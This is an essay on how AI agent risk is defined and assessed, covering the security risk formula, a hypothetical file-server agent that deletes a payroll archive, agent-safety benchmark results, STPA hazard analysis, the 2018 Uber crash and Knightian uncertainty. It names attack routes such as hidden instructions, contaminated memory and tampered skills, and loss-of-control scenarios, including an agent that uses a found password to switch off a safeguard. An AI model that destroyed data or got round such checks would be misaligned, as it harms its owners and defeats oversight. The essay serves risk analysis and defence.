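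But the think tank defines threat as the actors, intentions and capabilities that create pathways to harm, which is narrower than the NIST wording. It says that if AI remains an ordinary technology, the main source of threat is still a person, perhaps one with better tools. An AI system becomes a threat in its own right only as it grows more autonomous and powerful. Threat and vulnerability may then become harder to distinguish, because weak oversight could turn a powerful system into a threat.

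The file-server agent fits this scheme poorly. It is not powerful, and nobody intended harm, so the deletion has a weakness and a consequence but no obvious threat. If an assessor sets the threat to zero, the product is again zero. The Federation of American Scientists calls the formula a heuristic "and not a literal equation", which partly addresses this problem. It also says that risk from the behaviour of AI systems departs from many traditional models, which assume that assessors can trace a risk to an identifiable source. Its support for the old formula is therefore qualified, and NIST is a better source for someone who wants to keep the security definition.

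### Failures with no attacker

Classifications of agent failures now often include failures with no attacker. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, set out a framework from Singapore's government technology agency in which an agentic system can fail in three ways. Malicious people may manipulate it, its tools may malfunction, or the agent itself may perform badly, unreliably or against its intended purpose. For example, they class it as a security risk when an agent overwhelms a database with inefficient or repeated queries, although nobody is attacking the database.

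*Agent DoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, similarly lists hallucinations, flawed reasoning and poor tool choice as a source of risk arising from the agent's own decisions. However, it places its whole scheme under the heading of safety, partly because separate lists for safety and security give the same event two labels. So there is more agreement on including these failures than on what to call the list.

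*AgentCanary* (2026) is a set of 496 security tasks for agents, sorted by how the risk enters. In four of the five groups, someone has tampered with something or is giving malicious instructions. The remaining 55 tasks, classed as intrinsic failures, have no attacker. Li, Wang and colleagues compared *AgentCanary* with seven earlier sets of tests, only one of which covered such failures.

Each of the 55 tasks pairs an ordinary request with surroundings that make the obvious shortcut dangerous. The request may leave the target unclear, the records may be outdated or contradictory, or the operation may be irreversible, with safe limits that can't be worked out from the request alone. The tasks involve email, calendars, files, databases, system administration and social media, and the payroll deletion would fit well among them. A safe agent looks at the situation first, then narrows its action,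 asks for clarification or refuses a destructive default.

The agents worked in isolated copies of a computer system, with working tools and simulated services such as banking. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the complete record of each run, including which files had changed, and scored the agent from 0 to 1 on how well it had avoided harm. Runs that scored 0.5 or less counted as unsafe.

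On the tasks with no attacker, the share of unsafe runs ranged from 20.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 61.8 per cent for GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller model, with GPT-5.4 at 30.9 per cent. Nine of the twelve models failed more than a third of the tasks. The table compares the average across all twelve models with the averages for the other groups. The figure for malicious users comes from the basic tests, before the researchers strengthened the attacks.

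| How the risk enters | Tasks | Average share of unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious user gives the instructions | 46 | 35% |
| Hidden instructions in outside content | 181 | 9% |
| Somebody has contaminated the agent's memory | 104 | 42% |
| Somebody has tampered with an add-on skill | 110 | 62% |
| No attacker | 55 | 41% |

An assessment that counted only attackers would leave out the last row, although in these tests the agents did damage there about as often as when somebody had corrupted their memory. The researchers wrote the tasks to put agents in difficulty, so the results do not mean that agents cause harm in 41 per cent of ordinary jobs. The averages also depend on how hard the tasks in each group were, so they do not show that contaminated memory and ambiguous requests are equally dangerous in practice. The ranking of the models is uncertain too, because Claude Opus 4.6 did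 damage in only five fewer tasks than GLM-5, which had 29.1 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged every model's runs, including its own. Developers have released stronger models since, but even the best model in the test did damage in 11 of 55 tasks without anyone trying to make it.

### Factors that move together

A long-standing criticism of the security formula is that it multiplies its factors, and this criticism applies whatever the threat is. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, examined methods that used the formula to set priorities for protecting US infrastructure against terrorists. He argued that these methods can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk most. One reason is that the factors may rise and fall together, which the formula leaves out, so it can rank risks wrongly.

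Suppose the company adds a recycle bin to the file server, which lets staff recover a deleted folder on nine days out of ten. The attackers know about the bin and empty it, so their expected cost stays at $40,000 a year. For the agent, the assessor multiplies a daily threat of 0.0005 by a vulnerability of 0.1 and a consequence of $400,000, which gives $20 a day, or $7,300 a year. The attackers look more than five times as costly as the agent, so the company spends its money defending against them.

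But the bin stores deleted files in spare space on the same server. On the one day in twenty when the disk is nearly full, the bin has no room and every deletion is permanent. (The bin also fails on about as many other days for unrelated reasons, which accounts for the rest of the one day in ten.) The agent deletes folders only when the disk is nearly full, so its deletions are always permanent. The true cost is still $73,000 a year, and the agent should have been at the top of the list.

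Defenders of the definition can reply that the arithmetic is wrong. Vulnerability should be the bin's failure rate on the days when the agent deletes folders, which is 1, and the formula then gives $73,000. The definition also does not require multiplication. NIST says in a footnote that its model specifies no algorithm for combining the factors, and it recommends analysing chains of events because one event can change the likelihood of another.

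This reply is right about the recycle bin, but Cox's criticism goes further. Attackers adapt to defences, as DHS also recognises, so an estimate of threat may stop being true once somebody acts on it. According to the passage quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox recommended two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses among the defences.

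NIST calls this kind of response "threat shifting" and defines it only for adversaries, but the file-server agent would also move to another folder if the company locked the payroll archive. If the next folder holds contracts worth $300,000 and also has no second copy, locking the payroll archive reduces the expected loss from $73,000 to $54,750, a saving of $18,250. An assessor who holds the other factors fixed would credit the lock with saving the full $73,000.

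Cox's remedy is in one way easier to apply to an agent than to a terrorist, because the company can lock the folder on a copy of the server and watch what the agent does. It is harder in another way, because training can leave an agent with tendencies that appear only in situations nobody has tried, whereas a defender may understand roughly what a terrorist wants. This criticism therefore undermines the practice of multiplying three separate estimates, but not the definition itself. A company that kept multiplying them would misjudge its agent's risks even if it had put the agent on the list.

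### Permissions the company granted

Another objection is that an agent using only the permissions it was given exploits no vulnerability. When an agent deletes a folder it has permission to delete, there is no equivalent of the broken lock that lets a thief in. The security definition requires a vulnerability, so it seems not to apply.

NIST has a fairly good answer, because it counts weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls as vulnerabilities, along with faults in software. Most vulnerabilities arise because a control is missing or weak. The guide mentions deficient backups, so the lack of a second copy of the payroll archive would count as a vulnerability even if the agent's permission did not.

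It also describes vulnerabilities that emerge over time as an organisation's work changes. Permission to delete old folders was harmless while the server held only temporary files, but became a weakness when somebody put the payroll there. The standard remedy in security engineering is the principle of least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs. The CAISI request lists it among the practices organisations already apply to agents.

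Least privilege works less well for agents with broad jobs. The file-server agent has to delete files to do its work, but the company can exclude a few valuable folders without much loss. An agent that handles a manager's correspondence, payments and travel needs access to nearly everything, and its owner cannot predict which permissions it will need on a given day. If every permission it holds counts as a vulnerability, the term no longer separates weak systems from sound ones.

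Another difficulty is that the threat definition refers to "unauthorized access, destruction, disclosure, or modification of information". If "unauthorized" applies to the whole list, an authorised deletion is not a threat. A defender could say that the company authorised the agent to delete clutter but not the payroll. Most managers would agree, but this changes the test from what the system allowed to what its owner would have approved. Assessors can read what the system allowed from a list of permissions, but they have to guess what the owner would have approved, because nobody asked.

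An assessor can avoid this problem because NIST defines risk itself as a function of the harm an event would do and the likelihood that it occurs. Vulnerability is one factor in that likelihood, but the assessor can estimate the likelihood of the deletion from trials without deciding what the weakness was. This approach, however, is almost the same as the ISO/IEC Guide 51 definition of risk, the probability and severity of harm. The security definition can therefore cover the authorised agent, but most easily when it is applied in a way that hardly differs from the safety definition.

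### How much the word can hold

If a threat can be an enemy, a mistake, a flood or an agent doing its job, "threat" may mean little more than "cause of harm", and "security risk" may mean no more than "risk". Partly to keep their terms distinct, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), researchers from the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera AI, use narrower definitions in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*. They define a threat as an adversarial goal and security as protection against adversarial compromise. They place benign errors under safety, their wider category.

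The broad category is limited by the kind of harm. The CAISI request covers uncompromised models only where they threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. It therefore includes an agent that deletes payroll records, because that destroys information. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine may do far worse harm, but it falls outside the category if it affects none of the three properties. "Security risk" still means that at least one of these properties is in danger, but it no longer implies that somebody is endangering it on purpose.

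The narrow definition is also hard to apply consistently. Ghosh and colleagues list agents stuck in endless loops and agents that use up resources while pursuing misaligned goals as security problems, under the heading of availability, though neither needs an attacker. Later they say they will use "safety" and "security" interchangeably for the rest of the document. An engineer who sees a server stop responding may not know for hours whether an intruder or an agent caused it, and the same people have to restore the service either way.

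A company also has one budget, and it can compare the risk from attackers with the risk from the agent itself only if both are in the same assessment. This is probably the best practical reason for a broad definition, but the two risks may still need very different remedies. In *AgentCanary*, for example, Li and colleagues scored most tasks on whether the agent noticed the attack as well as on whether harm followed. They had to drop the first score for the 55 tasks with no attacker, because there was nothing to notice. They also tested three security add-ons meant to protect agents while they work. They ran these against malicious users, hidden instructions, contaminated memory, tampered skills and attacks spread over several sessions, but not on the tasks with no attacker.

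## The view that hazards, not threats, should be assessed

Safety engineers first ask which losses a company cannot accept, then which states of its system would allow those losses, and only then what could cause those states. This reverses the order used by people who list threats, and it lets safety engineers begin without a list of everything the system might do.

NIST also lets assessors work back from valuable assets, so the two views overlap. Safety engineers, however, work this way as standard, and they count harm the system does to outsiders as well as harm to the system.

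### Why hazards and not failures

Heidy Khlaaf argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that people who assess AI should adopt this approach. The security company Trail of Bits first published the paper in March 2023, so its examples are models such as GPT-3 rather than agents. The paper reappeared online in June 2026.

Khlaaf's definitions of hazard and risk are close to those in ISO/IEC Guide 51, and she treats "threat" as a term from security. In practice a threat can lead to a hazard or count as a type of hazard, so a safety assessment can contain a threat model. Khlaaf does not think a threat model can replace a safety assessment, because it aims to protect a system from its surroundings, while people mostly worry about AI's effects on its surroundings.

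This reverses NIST's scheme, in which "threat" is the broad category and includes accidents. The choice hardly matters for the payroll archive, since a careful assessor would find the danger under either scheme. It matters more for the chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. A security assessment can miss that danger, but it is plainly a hazard in Khlaaf's sense.

Khlaaf also objects to AI researchers defining safety as the prevention of failures, because the relationship between individual failures and accidents is often hard to determine. Methods that start from failures come largely from hardware engineering. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers consider how each part of a machine could fail and what would follow. This suits valves, which wear out at random and have an average lifespan that engineers can measure. Software fails when circumstances expose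 a flaw in its design, not because it wears out, and only a change to the design removes the flaw. Trained models are even harder to analyse this way, since their design determines how they learn but not what they learn.

Accidents can also happen when no part fails. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft landed. The sensors that detected touchdown also gave false signals when the lander's legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software's requirements did not include them. The software registered a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though the sensors behaved as expected and the software met its requirements.

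Khlaaf reasons similarly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human goals and values. She treats alignment as a kind of system requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do, and contrasts it with a safety requirement. For example, a driverless car's system requirement might be to get into the right lane before a turn. Its safety requirement might be that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The car could meet the system requirement by violating the safety requirement.

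Many alignment researchers would rightly object that an agent that destroys the payroll is not aligned with its owner, who never wanted that. Khlaaf's point still holds for third parties, because a system can do exactly what its owner wants and hurt someone else.

### Working back from the losses

The best-developed method of this kind is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised. It treats safety as a matter of control, so accidents happen when nothing keeps a system within safe limits, whether or not any part has failed. Leveson and Thomas divide the analysis into four steps, and the file server is simple enough to illustrate all four.

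The analyst first asks the people with a stake in the system which losses they consider unacceptable. Suppose the company names the permanent loss of records it needs and the interruption of its staff's work. Counting interruptions matters because, if only lost records counted, the best agent would be one that never deleted anything.

The analyst then draws the system boundary and looks for hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions in its surroundings. Leveson and Thomas advise including inside the boundary whatever the designers have some control over. The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. The company's boundary would enclose the server, the agent and the manager who sets the agent's permissions. For this analysis, that settles the earlier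 question of where the system ends.

Two hazards follow. The first is an *exposed record*, a record the company needs that exists in a single copy, which one command can remove. The second is a *full disk*. The exposed record covers the agent, a careless administrator, an intruder and a badly written script, and the analyst does not have to think of any of them yet. "The agent deletes the payroll" would be a poor choice of hazard because it names a component and a cause. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint. No single command may remove the only copy of a record the company needs, and the disk must always have free space.

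The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The manager gives the agent its 80 per cent target and its permissions, and receives a report on disk space. The agent sends the server commands to compress or delete, and receives the size of each folder and the date somebody last opened it. Leveson and Thomas say drawing the diagram can make flaws "painfully obvious". Here, the agent gets no information about whether a folder has a second copy, and the payroll staff, who know they need the archive, have no way to tell the agent or the manager.

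In the third step, the analyst takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA has four categories for this.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example for the agent's clean-up of the server | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The agent deletes nothing while temporary files fill the disk | Full disk |
| Somebody gives it when it is dangerous | The agent deletes a folder that is the only copy of records the company needs | Exposed record |
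| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent deletes a folder before the server has finished copying it elsewhere | Exposed record |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent goes on deleting folders after the disk has fallen below 80 per cent | Exposed record |

Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete. That completeness covers only the ways a command can be unsafe, and the analyst still has to think of the situations in the middle column. The manager's commands need the same analysis. For example, permission to delete becomes unsafe when somebody moves the payroll onto the server.

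The last step is to ask why an unsafe command might occur, and why a safe command might go wrong after the agent has sent it. The agent could delete the payroll archive because of accurate but misleading information: nobody has opened the folder for a year, but the staff need it for an audit. Leveson and Thomas give a similar example of an aircraft whose wheels lock as it skids, so the sensors correctly report a wheel speed of zero while the aircraft is still moving. To cover security, the analyst also asks how an adversary could produce the same result. The outsider who fills the disk with uploads, or hides an instruction in a document, is then listed as another cause of a deletion already in the table.

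An agent's command to send a folder to the recycle bin is normally safe, but it goes wrong if the bin has no room. An assessor who multiplied average figures missed this danger. An STPA analyst has to ask how the command could fail when the disk is nearly full, because that is when the agent gives it.

The company can now require the server to confirm that a second copy exists on another machine before it deletes anything, and require that payroll staff be able to mark folders as needed. If the confirmation is wrong one time in a hundred, the expected loss from the agent falls from $73,000 a year to $730. Locking the payroll folder alone left a loss of $54,750, because the agent moved on to the contracts. The new rule protects the contracts too, and cuts that figure to about $550. A more capable system might find a way round such a limit, but that is a separate question.

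STPA is a worst-case method that finds the harm and the routes to it. Leveson and Thomas deliberately do not argue about whether the worst case is likely, so the daily chance of 0.0005 and the one-in-a-hundred figure had to come from outside STPA. A company deciding whether to spend its money guarding against the attackers or the agent still needs such estimates.

Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every cause they found and many others, at much lower cost. In some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts had not been told about, and only STPA revealed the cause. These results are encouraging, but they come from the method's own developers. STPA's last step also depends heavily on skill. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposed a more formal procedure for that step, partly because new practitioners got stuck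 and reviewers needed a way to find gaps.

### Harm from a car that works as built

Car makers have written the same idea into a standard. Their older standard on electronic safety, ISO 26262, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. This definition leaves out a driver-assistance camera that works as designed but cannot cope with the road ahead. A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, covers such cases. ISO published a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in June 2022.

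ISO (2022) defines the safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies". These may be in the specification, for example if it omits horses that the car will meet, or in the performance, for example if the specification includes horses but the camera cannot recognise one at dusk. The preliminary version, ISO (2019), also covers misuse that designers could reasonably foresee, but excludes deliberate changes to how the system operates.

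The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. The examples here are for a self-steering car.

| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Low sun blinds the camera, as engineers saw in trials | The car follows a lorry on a dry road |
| **Unknown** | Something confuses the software that no engineer has thought of | The car passes an unusual vehicle that nobody considered, and copes |

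Engineers can reduce the known hazardous area by redesigning the car or restricting where people use it. They can also test each scenario in that area and estimate the remaining risk. They cannot do this for the unknown hazardous area, so the standard covers it in a separate clause. Engineers have to search for unknown scenarios, for example by driving the car in varied conditions, and each one they find moves into the known area. *What Is ISO 21448?*, an explainer from the German software firm Validas, says manufacturers must then update cars already on the road.

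The grid is useful because engineers who use it have to acknowledge that their list of scenarios is incomplete. Some risk analysts go further and add a single entry, the residual scenario, to cover everything unlisted. Whether a scenario is "known" depends on whose knowledge is considered, as it does with unpredicted behaviour.

Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, extend the approach to AI in general. They define AI hazards as the underlying causes of a system's inability to do what its designers intended, and list examples such as biased training data. Leveson and Thomas would call these causes of hazards, and they warn that confusing the two is a common mistake. The difference matters in practice because a list of causes is limited to what its compilers could imagine, and the safety engineers made the same complaint about lists of threats.

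### Tempe, Arizona, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An automated driving system was controlling the car, with one human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the car's record of the seconds before the crash. Most of the classifications in that record come from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

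| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Travelling along the next lane and not moving, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
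| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system holds back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounds an alert and starts to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | No new classification | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The system detected Herzberg in good time but never identified that she was crossing. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could no longer detect that she was moving sideways. It also predicted an object's path using a typical goal for that class of object, such as following the lane for a vehicle, but it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. According to the full report, the system could predict from a pedestrian's observed movement that they would cross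 mid-block, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Smart Cities Dive's summary, that the car was not programmed to react to jaywalkers, is less exact.

At detection, 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact, far more than the roughly 29 metres it needed to stop at the system's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. When the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and needed about 27 metres to stop at that limit. The local police estimated that the car could brake harder, at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. These stopping distances ignore the time brakes take to reach full force.

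Uber had programmed the one-second pause because it worried that the car would brake violently for false alarms. If the system could not avoid a collision within its braking limit after the pause, it was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. It relied on the operator to intervene, but she got no alert when the pause began and was looking down at her phone.

The system reported no sensor or system failure, and the investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. An assessment of failures would therefore have found none. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and named Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. According to Fortune (2019), Uber also had no formal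 safety plan and, less than five months before the crash, had cut the crew from two operators to one.

In STPA, the hazard would be a car that does not keep a safe distance from a person in the road, and an analyst could have identified it in 2018 without knowing anything about lidar. The unsafe control action is the failure to command braking. The analyst would then have asked how the system could misperceive a person in the road, and who would step in. The answers are in the NTSB's findings about the discarded tracking record, the pause and the single operator.

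Even before the crash, it was foreseeable that someone like Herzberg would cross the road away from a crosswalk. The median had four signs telling pedestrians not to cross there, and the NTSB wrote of an "anticipated safety risk". In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in one day along about 500 feet of the road, although a nearby musical event probably raised the number. It was much harder to foresee that repeated reclassification would erase the record of her movement. An analyst could still have guarded against that failure by requiring the car to slow down whenever something it could not identify was close to its lane.

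Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking record after reclassification. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### STPA and frontier AI

Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to the most advanced AI systems. In a table of techniques, Touzet and colleagues illustrate STPA with a company's process for releasing a language model. The unsafe command is an approval, in which an automated filter lets through a disguised request for dangerous laboratory instructions and the human who could overrule it is too slow. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a published outline of a safety argument for controlling an AI system. He concluded that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss, and suggested using it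 to check the coverage of existing safeguards.

The fullest attempt comes from Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They studied an AI company that lets a coding agent work on the company's own software, and asked how the company might become unable to constrain, check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They placed the system boundary around the whole company and identified six losses and eight hazards, one of which was that safeguards no longer match what the model can do. The three controllers in their control structure were the safety and security team, the software engineers and the agent itself.

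One unsafe command they found was a shutdown order that arrives after the agent has produced harmful output. The monitoring may have worked and the staff may have decided correctly, but the warning waited in a queue or approval took too long. This is plausible because Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews an agent's work after the session has ended. Looking for a failed component would not reveal the problem, since the design itself allows the delay.

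Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. In the first, they checked published safety frameworks and regulations and found a named role with authority to temporarily expand a model's use before an audit, but none with authority to reduce it. The second method, which looks for dangers that develop through ordinary work, suggested that human reviewers tend to confirm the agent's own explanation of its code instead of judging the code independently. The agent's code also gradually becomes part of the tests and examples people use to judge its later code.

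Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic company from public documents, so they cannot say whether what they describe happens in practice. They did not rank the dangers because nobody outside the companies has the data to do so. They also used language models to suggest scenarios, and they acknowledge that other analysts would probably have produced a different set. STPA needed little adaptation, but the method for studying ordinary work assumes that technology behaves consistently, and they had to drop that assumption for an AI agent. That method also assumes that nobody is deliberately evading the controls.

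*RL-STPA* (2026) expresses less confidence that STPA transfers easily to systems that learn how to act through trial and reward. It argues that the method's steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpretation for a trained controller, whose decision rule nobody wrote. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted the method for AI systems with opaque workings and uncertain abilities, and found that it could detect potential sources of harm in both development and operation.

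*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to the AI tools that engineers have started to use for safety analysis. The dangers it identified include an unlogged call to the model, a report released with unresolved errors, and a tampered description that steers the whole analysis. None of these is a fault of the model, so testing the model alone would probably not have revealed them.

These studies all show that analysts can use STPA to produce plausible and specific lists of dangers in AI systems. None of them tests whether companies that use STPA have fewer accidents, or compares it with a threat assessment of the same system by equally skilled people.

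### Systems without a fixed purpose

The main objection is that hazard analysis needs a defined use and a known control structure, which general-purpose AI lacks. The designers of an aircraft braking system know what it will be used for, but the developer of a language model does not know whether a customer will use it to draft wills, tutor children or manage a file server. Each of these uses has its own losses, controllers and hazards.

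Khlaaf concedes most of this. She writes that the lack of a defined operating envelope has made the risks of general models intractable to evaluate, because they have so many applications. She proposes first defining the *operational design domain*, a term makers of driverless cars use for the conditions in which a car should operate, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Khlaaf extends it to AI with five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the route by which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. The assessor works through their combinations. One example is a skin cancer classifier whose training data poorly represents people with darker skin, so it may miss their cancers.

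A model used in many fields would need a separate assessment for each intended use. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design under specific requirements rather than certifying a generic vehicle for every purpose. She considers it unproductive to insist on first evaluating a model for every conceivable task.

This works well for the company with the file server, which knows what its agent is for, who depends on the server and which records matter. It helps the agent's developer much less, because it passes most of the work to customers who may not have a safety engineer, and because some dangers arise before any customer is involved. Carlucci and colleagues avoided the problem by assessing the developer's own use of its agent, where it can describe the system it is running.

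Defining a domain also doesn't guarantee that the description is adequate. The Tempe car had a defined domain. Uber's software would drive only on routes it had already mapped, and the company limited testing to 45 mph and ruled out highways, heavy rain and snow. The crash happened on a mapped route, on a dry road, within the speed limit. Schnitzer and colleagues sensibly put inadequate specification of the operating domain first on their list of AI hazards.

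Leveson and Thomas reply that an analyst can begin the control structure with one controller, one command and one controlled process, and add the rest as they learn more. They also stress that drawing a command in the diagram does not imply that it will be obeyed, since the method is partly meant to work out how each component might misbehave. An analyst can therefore start work on an agent without understanding how it chooses its actions.

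The reply is weaker when an agent can acquire commands that are not in the diagram. Suppose the agent in the payroll story finds an administrator's password and can now switch off the check for a second copy, a command nobody listed. The exposed record is still the right hazard, and the company could still protect the archive by keeping a copy that the server's administrator cannot reach. But an analyst who wrote requirements only for the commands in the diagram would have missed the new route. An agent that can write and run its own programs raises the same problem from the start, because the single command "run a program" covers almost anything a computer can do.

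## The view that risk must include what the assessors do not know

An agent that can write and run its own programs can do things that are not on any analyst's list of threats, hazards or commands. Some risk analysts therefore want an assessment to report how much the assessors do not know, as well as the dangers they have thought of, and some of them include that ignorance in the definition of risk.

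When an assessor adds up the expected losses from a list of scenarios, each harmful scenario missing from the list makes the total too low, unless the assessor has overestimated something else. For an old technology the missing amount may be small, because decades of accidents have lengthened the list, but agents have no such history. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents can also create new routes to failure that do not appear in the diagrams engineers draw for physical machinery. When the company locked its payroll folder, for example, the agent moved on to the contracts, which may not have been on anyone's list until then.

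Testing is of limited help because, as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, a tester who fails to bring out an ability has not shown that the system lacks it. Before the experiments on emergent misalignment, a careful developer fine-tuning a model on computer code had no reason to list "recommends harmful acts when asked about something else" as a risk.

Touzet and colleagues describe the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from chance. They attribute it to the shortage of historical data, large gaps in the analysis of AI risk, the refusal to give outsiders access to model weights, and the difficulty of interpreting what training has produced. More research and openness would reduce some of this uncertainty, but Touzet and colleagues expect it to persist for as long as developers build models in the current way.

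### Knight's distinction

The usual starting point is a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) to explain why businesses make profits. He kept the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure because they know how outcomes are distributed in a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. He called it "uncertainty" when people do not know the distribution, usually because the situation is too unusual to have similar cases to count.

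Knight thought a measurable risk was hardly an uncertainty at all. A firm with a thousand warehouses that loses about three a year to fire can treat the fires as a regular cost. Competition would eventually remove any profit from bearing such a risk, so he traced profit to the uncertainty that nobody can measure.

On the file server, the attackers are close to a risk in Knight's sense because the company has a record of past attempts, but it has no such record of the agent deleting the payroll, so that is closer to an uncertainty. If the agent's manufacturer has supplied the same agent to 5,000 companies, it can count the deletions, and the same chance may be a risk for the manufacturer. Knight observed that even true uncertainties become somewhat more regular in groups. But 5,000 copies of one model have the same weights, so an odd situation that misleads one copy would probably mislead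 the rest, and the losses might come all at once instead of averaging out.

Knight qualified his distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty. He wrote that a person who faces a single decision has no reason to treat the two differently, because people turn their opinions into rough odds and act on them as they would on any other odds. He also mentioned events so revolutionary and unexpected that one can hardly call the failure to predict them an error of judgement. These events resemble unforeseeable behaviour in AI systems.

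Knight excluded unmeasured dangers from "risk", while the analysts in this section want to include them, which causes some confusion. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2025) take a middle position in *AI-Related Risk and Uncertainty*. They observe that the European Union's AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and that people often use AI where nobody can meaningfully quantify the uncertainty. They would keep the word "risk" but have discussions of AI cover both measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty. Their main example of the unmeasurable kind is general-purpose systems.

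### The set of triplets

Engineers who assessed nuclear reactors could not leave the matter there, since they had to give regulators an answer. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that to ask about a risk is to ask three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is the whole set of them:

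*R* = {⟨*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*⟩}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Here *i* numbers the scenarios and *N* is how many the assessor has listed. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence rather than probability times consequence, because the product makes a rare disaster equal to a frequent nuisance.

Kaplan and Garrick then took up a criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment of nuclear power published in 1975. The criticism was that the real list of scenarios is infinite, so any analysis is incomplete, and that the scenarios nobody has thought of are the ones to worry about. They replied first that this cannot be a reason to reject reactors in particular, since an analysis of whatever replaced them would be incomplete too. That is correct but does not settle much, because some lists are far less complete than others. If the company replaced its agent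 with a clerk who cleared the disk by hand, the clerk might also do something unlisted, but employers have long experience of clerks' mistakes, so the clerk's list would probably be more complete.

Their second reply was to change the formalism so that the assessor adds one more category, the residual scenario *s*ₙ₊₁, which by definition contains every scenario not already on the list. The set of triplets then runs from 1 to *N* + 1 and is logically complete.

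The table applies this to the file server. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, allows a frequency instead of a probability when an event can recur, so the third column gives the expected number of times a year. The figures for the attackers and the payroll deletion were given earlier, and the rest are assumptions.

| *i* | Scenario *sᵢ* | Times per year *pᵢ* | Consequence *xᵢ* | Product |
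|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent deletes too little, and a full disk stops work | 0.5 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | Attackers destroy the payroll archive | 0.1 | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| 3 | The agent deletes the payroll archive | 0.1825 | $400,000 | $73,000 |
| 4 | The disk breaks, and the payroll and contracts are both lost | 0.01 | $700,000 | $7,000 |
| 5 | Anything else (the residual scenario) | 0.02 | $2,000,000 | $40,000 |

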